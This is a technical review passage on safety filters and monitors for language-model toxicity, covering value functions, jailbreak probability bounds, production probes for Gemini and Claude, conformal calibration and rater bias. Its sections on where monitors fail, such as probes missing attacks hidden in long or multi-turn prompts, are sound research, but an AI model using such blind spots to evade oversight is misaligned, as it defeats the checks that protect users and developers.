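This probability can also be calculated backwards, from later states to earlier ones. In the example, it is 1 after "are" and 0.1 after "deserve", so from "People like you" it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64. All three harmless beginnings are unsafe with a limit of 5%, but "People like you deserve" is safe with a limit of 50%.

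Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for real models in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. For each of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, they followed at most the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 continuations per request. A language model judged which continuations were harmful. None of the four models gave a harmful answer with greedy decoding, but the probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

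These figures are lower bounds under the same judge's labels, because the method counts every discarded token as unknown. If the two most probable tokens have a combined probability of 90% at each step, the tree covers only 43% of the total probability after eight steps. To check the method, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. Prompts with a higher calculated probability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

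*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor called StreamGuard to predict the average harmfulness of likely continuations. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each, and a safety classifier scores them. "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score because most continuations are harmful. An opening such as "The" gets a low score even if it comes from an unsafe answer, whereas copying the answer's label to every token would mark it as unsafe.

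In a test on 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. A comparable monitor that detects text that is already unsafe flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard was trained on continuations from a fixed group of models, so its predictions may be less accurate for a model that continues text differently.

The risk of toxic text also grows with the number of answers a model gives. If each answer has a 1% chance of being toxic, there is a 63% chance of at least one toxic answer in 100. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate a lower bound on how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. The bound holds with a chosen probability.

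Sampling a limited number of continuations cannot prove that toxic text is unreachable. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026), which studies correct answers to benchmark questions, defines reachability relative to the temperature and the number of samples. It calls an answer that does not appear in the samples "unobserved" rather than impossible. For example, if 25 sampled continuations are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a toxic one is below about 11%.

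### Bounding the classifier's score

Backward reachability finds the states that lead to failures, while forward reachability finds all the results a set of inputs can produce. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses the forward approach to bound a toxicity classifier's score when the input vectors change slightly.

The classifier reads one token at a time and updates its own internal state:

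x(t) = A x(t − 1) + B u(t)

Here u(t) is the token's input vector, and A and B are learned matrices. Suppose that every coordinate of every input vector can change by up to δ. If a is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and b is the same quantity for B, each coordinate of the state can change by at most

δb (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹)

When a is below 1 (the contraction condition), this sum never exceeds δb / (1 − a), however long the text is. With b = 1 and δ = 0.001, the bound after 64 tokens is about 0.06 for a = 0.999 and 2.9 for a = 1.091. The possible change can stay bounded even when a is 1 or more, although Thapliyal claims that it always grows without limit. For example, if the only nonzero entry of A is a 2 off the diagonal, a is 2, but the possible change stops growing after two tokens.

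Thapliyal trained small classifiers on online comments, with and without a penalty that pushes *a* below 1. With δ = 0.0001, the method proved that no allowed change could alter the classification for 59% of correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41% without it. With δ = 0.001, the figures were 25.7% and 0.3%. A change of 0.0001 is smaller than the effect of a typical typing error, so the higher percentages cover very little variation in real text.

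The bound applies to small changes in a given text. It could limit the classifier's future scores only if the future tokens were already known almost exactly, so it cannot replace a value function.

### How classifier errors affect the value function

A value function can only predict failures that the classifier detects. If the predicted continuations are correct and h is wrong by at most η at every state, V is also wrong by at most η. However, a single large error in h can affect V at many earlier states. Suppose the model would usually write Miyaoka and Inoue's "clumsy" sentence, and the classifier labels the text toxic at that word. V is then negative at "You" and "You are" too. It stays negative despite the sentence's kind ending because V depends on the lowest value of h.

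If the classifier misses an insult, the filter can choose toxic text. Suppose the classifier gives "People like you are trash" a score of 0.4 instead of 0.7. This raises h for the text from −0.2 to 0.1, and V after "are" also rises to 0.1. A filter that looks for the best correction would then allow "are" and choose "trash" over "vermin".

The shape of h matters even when its sign is correct. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues note that classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels often give nearly constant values on each side of the boundary, with a sudden jump between them. In their simulation, V had the same shape, so it barely distinguished risky actions from safe ones until failure was close. They prove that the steepness of V is at most a multiple of the steepness of h, so making h smoother can help. A robot arm completed its task safely in 80% of trials with a smoother h and training data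 that included the robot's ordinary actions, compared with 38% with a filter that switched abruptly to a backup action.

Developers can change the threshold without retraining, because subtracting 0.1 from h everywhere also subtracts 0.1 from an undiscounted V. *AnySafe* (2025) proves this for an exactly computed value function but notes that approximate methods add errors.

Such errors can add to those made by the classifier and by the model that predicts future states. For this reason, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy claim no formal assurance for their robot filter. They trained it to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles, and it also worked with Skittles bags of other colours. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, probably because these bags were stiffer and moved differently than its model predicted.

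## Whether a learned boundary can carry a guarantee

A filter can keep a hidden state inside the safe set and still let toxic text through if the boundary is in the wrong place. The safety argument therefore needs its second premise, that every state in the safe set yields text scoring at or below the threshold. The usual evidence is that a classifier labelled most of a test set correctly, which is much weaker than the premise.

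### Average-case, high-probability and worst-case guarantees

An average-case result gives an error rate over a collection of examples. For instance, LiSeCo's probes in the middle layers classified 90% of held-out comments correctly. A high-probability guarantee uses a sample to bound a rate with a stated confidence. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain none that score above the threshold, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of answers to similar prompts do. A worst-case guarantee covers every state, including those that no test reached.

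The second premise is a worst-case claim, so average accuracy cannot establish it. A classifier that correctly labeled 99.99% of the roughly 10^45 possible ten-token texts would still mislabel about 10^41 of them. The barrier theorems likewise require the error η of a smooth substitute to be small at every state. If the evidence about the boundary holds only with high probability, so does the conclusion about the text, even when the theorem about the filter holds in every case.

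### Many tokens and few toxic texts

A filter checks every token, so small error rates add up. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless states and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in 87% of harmless 200-token texts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). To flag only 1% of these texts, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per token. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which lowers the 87%. If the probe flagged either every token in a harmless text or none, the figure would be 1%.

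The rarity of toxic text causes another problem. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are toxic and that a classifier is right about 90% of the toxic texts and 90% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 toxic texts | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless texts | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or 8%, are correct. The other 990 make the filter alter harmless texts, but they do not weaken the safety guarantee, which depends on the ten misses. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but increase the misses.

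Much better classifiers have the same difficulty. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested one that caught 99.6% of phishing and spam emails and wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate ones. When 2% of emails were malicious, 29% of the emails it flagged were legitimate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare classifiers only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because the usual measure of average performance is unreliable at the low rates a product needs.

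They also reduce the effect of isolated errors by smoothing the scores. If s_t is the score at token t, the smoothed score is

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}

A single score of 0.9 among zeros gives a smoothed score of 0.45, and a second 0.9 directly after it gives 0.675. With a threshold of 0.6, one stray error no longer raises an alarm. But a one-word insult could also go unflagged, unless the states after it still score highly.

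### How a filter changes its own data

A test set contains states that the model produced on its own, whereas a filter creates new ones. In the earlier one-dimensional example, states above 2 are unsafe. Suppose that the states follow a standard normal distribution and that training has placed the boundary at 2.1. The classifier then misclassifies only the states between 2 and 2.1, which make up 0.5% of all states, and every state it flags is unsafe.

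A filter that makes the smallest correction moves each flagged state to exactly 2.1. The classifier is 99.5% accurate, but the same 2.3% of states are above 2 before and after filtering, because the filter moves every flagged state into the strip where the classifier is wrong.

Minimal corrections in a language model also end at or near the boundary, where examples are hardest to label and errors are most common. The corrected states probably match no real text. In general, optimising against a classifier leads to inputs that it misclassifies.

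The simplest remedy is a margin. If the filter keeps every state at or below 1.9, all the corrected states in the example are safe, but the filter also moves the 0.6% of states between 1.9 and 2. The margin gives a worst-case guarantee only if the developer knows that the boundary is never off by more than 0.2. It also doesn't protect against a separate pocket of unsafe states that the classifier confidently labels as safe.

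Another remedy is to train on the kinds of states the filter will be used on. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that their robot's value function had been trained almost entirely on a backup policy's cautious actions, although the filter used it to evaluate the robot's ordinary actions. They changed the training data so that half of it came from ordinary actions. Without this change, the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials. For text, a developer could generate answers with the filter on, score them, and add the corrected states to the training data. The retrained filter would make different corrections, so the developer would have to repeat the test, and the result would still measure only average performance.

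### Saturated scores

Classifiers whose scores level off away from the boundary also give misleading margins. Suppose that a probe computes the log-odds z of toxicity and converts them into a score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with a threshold of 0.5:

| Log-odds z | Score | Margin | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.4933 | 0.0066 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.49995 | 0.00005 |

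In log-odds, the last state is twice as far from the boundary as the one before it, but their margins are nearly equal. The margin's slope is also close to zero on both sides of the boundary, so a filter that follows it gets little information about where to move the state. LiSeCo avoids this problem by working directly with the log-odds, which change at a constant rate. A neural network's log-odds can also level off, particularly if training gives no further reward once an example is on the correct side by a set amount.

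Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to training. They choose random points on the straight lines between safe and unsafe states and penalise the classifier by (‖∇h‖ − β)², which pushes the length of the gradient towards a chosen value β. In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the largest change in h during a single step from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy.

The penalty mainly made the filter less obstructive. When a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, the filter prevented every spill with or without the penalty, but adding the penalty reduced the share of trials in which the robot failed to lift the bag from 62% to 20%.

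*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty and checks the result by comparing h with the true distance to the nearest obstacle, where the simulator provides it. Toxicity has no such true distance, so nobody could check a text classifier's margins this way.

The penalty alone guarantees nothing, because it limits the slope only on average and only at the sampled points. Even a proven limit would have restricted use. The theorem that links the steepness of the value function V to that of h states that

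L_V ≤ L_h · max{1, (1 − d) / (1 − d·L_f)}

Here L_V and L_h are the steepest slopes of V and h, d is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The theorem requires d·L_f to be below 1, so with d = 0.99, the distance between two states may grow by at most about 1% per step. Text generation breaks this condition whenever a tiny change in a state switches the next token. A smooth boundary can also be in the wrong place, as one at 2.1 would be.

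### Probes in deployed models

The best evidence on how probes behave outside their training data comes from AI companies, which use them to detect dangerous requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts and multi-turn conversations for training, then tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in every category. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

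Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted sum of errors, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack because real attacks are very rare. The long test prompts contained whole software repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
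|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 features, each at its highest token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

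The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the harmful part. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest value instead causes false alarms, because every extra token is another chance of one. The probe that did this flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82.1% of long ones. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average worked much better, even though this probe was also trained only on shorter prompts.

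No method was best in every column, so a low error rate on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of a low error rate on another. Even two probes with the same design and training data can perform differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, but another version often did much better on the test data.

Anthropic's probes are trained to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. As with BarrierSteer, they had labels only for whole exchanges, but they gave the most weight to tokens where the probe already predicted harm. The probe could therefore score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, even if the exchange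 later turned harmful. During training they also averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens.

In December 2025, a two-stage system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined score led to refusal in 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those sent on. A low threshold makes sense when an alarm only triggers a second check. A safety filter that changed hidden states at the same threshold would alter over 100 times as many exchanges as the full system refused.

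These probes are useful, but they detect misuse rather than toxicity, and they do not change the states they read. Their published error rates are averages over particular sets of prompts, and neither company presents its probes as a guarantee.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

If a classifier is unreliable on unfamiliar states, a filter can avoid those states too. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this for robots. They train several networks to predict the next hidden state and use their disagreement u as a measure of unfamiliarity. The new constraint function is

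min{h, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale. With h = 0.3, κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.7, the result is −0.2, so the state counts as unsafe although the classifier considers it safe.

The filter has to measure how unfamiliar the step is, as well as how unfamiliar the resulting state is. In one simulation, the training data never included a car in the forbidden area. Checking whether the predicted state looked familiar identified only 56% of the unsafe states, while measuring disagreement about the step identified 95%. The model sometimes wrongly predicted a familiar state, for example that a car about to hit an obstacle would suddenly appear in a safe place. A text filter could have a similar problem if later layers made a strange corrected state look ordinary.

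In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack. It failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened far more often, 38% of the time instead of 7%, and the arm left the task unfinished in 8% of trials instead of 1%.

Seo and colleagues choose ε so that familiar sequences rarely trigger an alarm. Their statistical guarantee covers only these false alarms. It does not ensure that the filter recognises unfamiliar states or that the classifier is right about familiar ones. They distinguish this guarantee about one component from a guarantee about the whole system.

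When a filter corrects a language model's state, the result is almost always a state that no prompt could have produced. The filter would therefore have to accept states that are merely close to ones a prompt could produce. Sometimes no available correction may be both close enough and safe.

### Conformal calibration of the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however poor the classifier is. Suppose a developer has 199 toxic texts that were not used in training and wants to miss at most 5% of toxic texts. The developer sorts the texts by classifier score and flags any new text that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. A new toxic text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, so the chance that it scores below the tenth lowest is 10/200, or 5%. For a limit of 1%, the developer would need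 at least 99 toxic texts.

The method requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration examples and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) relies on this condition to set the threshold at which a backup controller takes over when a robot is likely to spill a bottle.

The same calculation can limit false alarms for whole texts instead of tokens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates its alarm on the highest score in each successful robot episode. For text, the developer would record the highest token score in each of 199 harmless texts and flag only tokens that score above the 190th lowest of these scores. At most 5% of new harmless texts would then contain any flag, even if the errors within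 each text are correlated. The robot study also describes a method that tests each threshold against limits on both false alarms and missed early warnings, and uses none if no threshold meets both.

Calibration cannot make a classifier better at telling the two groups apart. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, Bista and colleagues compared thresholds set on ordinary validation data with conformal ones:

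| Classifier | Legitimate emails flagged, ordinary / conformal | Malicious emails caught, ordinary / conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% / 0.6% | 99.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 93.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost the most because it gave only ten different scores, so the next available threshold was far too strict.

A calibrated probe can also abstain when its confidence is low. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses such probes to predict a language model's later behaviour, and falls back on the model's answer when they abstain. On one dataset, abstaining raised the share of correct predictions only from 88% to about 90%.

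The 5% limit in the example is an average over all toxic texts. If polite insults made up 4% of them, the classifier could miss every one and still meet the limit. The limit also weakens when the data change. Bista and colleagues state that a limit of α becomes α + ε if the new distribution differs from the original by ε in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A filter that moves states exactly onto the boundary creates a distribution that barely overlaps with the natural one, so for those states ε is close to 1 and the limit is useless.

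### Testing the whole system

Calibrating with the filter switched on removes this problem. The developer fixes every setting, generates answers to a random sample of prompts and bounds the error rate of the complete system. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a method that checks the text after each claim and rewrites the claim if a guardrail model scores it as too risky. If 1,000 test answers have an average risk of zero, its formula limits the system's average risk to 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the limit rises to about 1.9% if the test average is 1%.

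The theorem is worded as though it bounded the risk of each answer, but the formula bounds only the average. At an average rate of 0.3%, a million answers could include 3,000 unsafe ones. Trying several settings on the same sample also weakens the guarantee. If the developer divides the 5% chance of error equally among ten settings, a setting with no unsafe answers in 1,000 gets a limit of 0.53% instead of 0.3%.

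The guardrail model defines the risk, so this result is a high-probability version of the second premise and does not address the third. A separate theorem about which texts the rewriting produces assumes that an unsafe text stays unsafe however it continues. This assumption could fail when a text quotes an insult and condemns it in the next sentence.

Human ratings can replace the guardrail's judgement during calibration. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, generate several answers per prompt and accept only those with a machine toxicity score below a calibrated threshold. They choose the threshold to limit the average human toxicity rating among, for example, the worst 10% of prompts. If no answer qualifies, the model declines to respond. The method allows any amount of disagreement between the machine score and human ratings,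 but a score that matches the ratings poorly makes the model generate more answers before one qualifies.

They tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and it kept the measured risk within the chosen limits. However, they simulated the human ratings with Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. The least wasteful version has a guarantee only as the sample size approaches infinity, while two stricter versions have guarantees for any sample size. All three guarantees apply only to prompts from the same distribution as the calibration data.

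### Local certification

A worst-case guarantee is possible in a small neighbourhood of a state. If the slope of a probe's score never exceeds L and a state has a score m away from the decision threshold, the probe gives every state within a distance of m / L of it the same label. To show that this label is correct, a developer also needs the true score of at least one state and a limit on how fast the true score can change.

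Suppose the model's actual continuation from a state x scores within 0.02 of the probe's prediction, and neither score has a slope above 0.5. At a distance r from x, the two scores can differ by at most 0.02 + (0.5 + 0.5)r. Within a distance of 0.1, they differ by at most 0.12, so a margin of 0.12 is enough for the second premise to hold everywhere within that distance.

Two obstacles prevent this method from covering the whole safe set. With greedy decoding, the true score jumps wherever the chosen token changes, so its slope is unbounded. An expected score is smooth, but covering the set would take too many balls. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, halving their radius multiplies the number needed by about 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is more than 10¹²⁰⁰.

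A developer who needs a worst-case guarantee about the score can get one more directly by running the text classifier on each finished answer and withholding any that scores above the threshold. Every answer that reaches the user then satisfies the second premise, whatever errors the probe makes. But the user has to wait for the complete answer, and the hidden-state filter only reduces how often answers are rejected.

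## Whether the score measures toxicity

The third premise of the safety argument, that text scoring at or below the threshold is not toxic, is false whenever the scorer misses a toxic text. False alarms do not make the premise false, but they affect some groups more than others.

### Competing definitions

Jigsaw's definition, rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, is only one of several. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish it from hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Research on chatbots also covers harmful assistance, such as instructions for a crime. Three invented texts show how far these definitions differ:

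| Text | Rude enough to drive people away? | Hate speech? | Harmful assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a moron would ask that." | Yes | No | No |
| "Women are simply not suited to serious work, bless them." | Debatable | Yes | No |
| Courteous instructions for poisoning a neighbour's dog | No | No | Yes |

Jigsaw's definition has two versions. The public one requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters accepted either condition alone. A comment can meet one condition without the other. In one experiment Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so some readers had found the posts engaging.

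A score for one concept can measure a related one poorly. Hartmann and colleagues report a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, where 1 is perfect, so moving the threshold cannot turn a region for toxicity into a good one for incivility.

The filters in this literature also measure different things. Miyaoka and Inoue open their paper by discussing harmful and toxic text, but their classifier measures positive sentiment. "My grandfather died on Tuesday" is neither positive nor toxic, while "We humiliated those idiots and I loved every minute" could be both. The main tests of SaP and BarrierSteer used harmful requests, so a refusal that insults the user could count as a success. Of the filters that change hidden states, LiSeCo and BRT-Align come closest to testing toxicity, because their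 scorers detect toxic or offensive language.

### Who does the rating

Ratings depend on what raters know about the writer. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that the use of African American English in two widely used collections of rated tweets correlated with the labels "offensive" (0.42) and "abusive" (0.35).

Classifiers learned the same pattern. One trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for the dialect, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Perspective gave a score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, and 6% to "I saw him yesterday".

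The researchers then asked paid raters whether tweets could offend anyone, using the same tweets with three sets of instructions. Raters answered "yes" for 42.5% of the tweets in the dialect when given no further information, 33.1% when told the dialect, and 30.1% when asked to consider the writer's likely race.

Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). More conservative raters tended to find African American English more toxic. In a second study, with 571 posts and fewer raters, the associations for anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction. Perspective's scores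 for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs better than they matched other people's ratings.

Newer models still show the dialect effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in the dialect. Eighteen of the models labeled the dialect version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Such comparisons need pairs that mean the same thing, so *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, uses a second model to translate its dialect prompts back into standard English and compares the results with the originals.

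Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, an open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard English on average. Ghimire considers the threshold for blocking text a greater concern than the biased score, because a person chooses it and it looks neutral. If one group's harmless texts score around 0.3 and another's around 0.54, a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the second group's texts.

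### One boundary for people who disagree

With labels like Jigsaw's, a score of 0.3 predicts that three raters in ten would call the text toxic. The score is the same whether those three are a random selection or everyone in the sample who belongs to the group under attack.

Some newer work therefore predicts disagreement among raters instead of averaging their ratings. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use raters' demographic details or past ratings, and others designed to match the whole distribution of ratings. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report how much people agree and to document disagreement between groups.

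A safety filter still has to turn these predictions into one constraint function. Suppose groups A and B rate two texts, and the threshold is 0.5. The first is a coded insult against group A, and the second is a friendly greeting in group A's dialect.

| Score used | Coded insult | Friendly greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A who call it toxic | 0.90 (unsafe) | 0.05 (safe) |
| Share of group B who call it toxic | 0.10 (safe) | 0.70 (unsafe) |
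| Average, with group A as 20% of raters | 0.26 (safe) | 0.57 (unsafe) |
| Average, with group A as 60% of raters | 0.58 (unsafe) | 0.31 (safe) |
| Higher of the two groups' shares | 0.90 (unsafe) | 0.70 (unsafe) |

The average rating reverses both verdicts when the mix of raters changes. Taking the stricter group's view catches the insult, but it also lets group B forbid group A's ordinary speech.

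A separate region for each community would use only group A's ratings here and give sensible answers for both texts. But members of the same community also disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Telling raters to assume the writer belonged to the community hardly improved agreement.

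The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim it represents the communities. The result still shows that membership alone does not produce consistent labels. A region built from six members' ratings could be quite different if six other members provided the ratings.

Whether a slur is toxic can depend on who uses it, but this creates less ambiguity for a chatbot than for a social media post. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) argue in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a language model has no identity, so its text should not use reclaimed slurs even where members of the targeted community safely could. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications. Translation and summaries of other people's posts are likely examples.

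That argument amounts to a policy, and a developer could draw a region for each policy instead of each community. Some open classifiers, such as Llama Guard, already accept a written policy as part of their input. This makes the choice of definition visible, but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the policy makes that choice. Written rules also leave room for dispute. Sap and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters disagree widely even when researchers give them a definition of hate speech.

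### What a low score can hide

Text can be toxic without containing a toxic word. One of the 15 posts in *Annotators with Attitudes*, "I don't get government benefits just for being white", contains no insult or swearword. White raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and Black raters rated them 3.85. Readers need background knowledge to see what such a post implies, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech for this reason.

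Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because it does not change the order of the scores. If a veiled insult scores 0.3, any threshold that flags it also flags "I saw his ass yesterday", which scores 0.95. The region would have to include much harmless speech to include polite hostility.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. An insult near the end of a long answer would therefore not have affected the score.

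The same threshold can also correspond to different levels of toxicity in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter based on these scores would block the insult in English and allow it in Hindi. Perspective errs in the opposite direction for German, which it rates as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic measures of rewritten toxic text with human judgements in nine languages and also found weaker agreement for German and Hindi.

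### A score that changes

Slurs and coded language change, so a scorer needs updates to stay accurate. But each update moves the boundary of the safe set. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting researchers choose which version to use. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and colleagues reporting that a later version halved the number of prompts scored as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts and changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a standard benchmark.

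A filter with its own probe avoids sudden changes because the probe keeps the scoring it learned. But its region then stays the same while language changes. If the developer retrains the probe on new scores, the old test results do not apply to the new region.

When Jigsaw closes Perspective, nobody will be able to score new text with it or check old results, and Jigsaw will offer no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which allows comparisons on those texts only. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service keeps the same name for its latest model when it updates it, so the model can change without notice, as Perspective's did.

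### When the score becomes the target

Welbl and colleagues tested how human judgements change when developers lower an automatic toxicity score. They reduced toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways: removing high-scoring documents from the training data, generating up to four continuations and keeping one with a low score, or steering the hidden states with a classifier. They scored the results with Perspective and used a separate classifier to select the continuations.

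| Method | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 87% |
| Selecting continuations | 5% | 31% |
| Selecting continuations and strictest training filter | 1% | 8% |

A prompt counts if at least one of its 25 continuations scored above 0.5. People also rated 300 continuations for each version of the model. Average human ratings improved along with the automatic scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic.

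High Perspective scores became unreliable after strong interventions, when people judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The share of a scorer's flags that are correct can fall after an intervention, even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose a scorer flags 1,000 texts, of which 800 are toxic, and an intervention removes 95% of the toxic texts but only half of the harmless ones. That leaves 40 toxic and 100 harmless texts, so the share of correct flags falls from 80% to 29%. Lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

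A newer study, *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), seems to contradict this, but its counts are less reassuring than its agreement rates. It edits a model's parameters to prevent unsafe answers, and reports that human labels agreed with its safety classifier in 95% to 98% of cases. For English, the classifier found 84 unsafe answers before the edit and people found 88, so the classifier missed at least four. After the edit, the classifier found seven and people found three, so at least four of its seven flags were wrong, despite 96% agreement.

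### Lost text about and by minorities

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering the training data changed the models' loss on different texts. The loss is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. Before filtering, it was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Filtering also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African American English and tweets in white-aligned English.

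*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same kind of damage with several methods, including one that uses a toxicity classifier during decoding, as some safety filters do. Data filtering has the same problem. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text from training data and found that those based on word lists or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

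For filters that act during generation, the loss can hide such damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token of an n-token text rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors would have ε = 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook. The perplexity figures for safety filters have a similar weakness, because a model that never mentions gay people can still write fluently.

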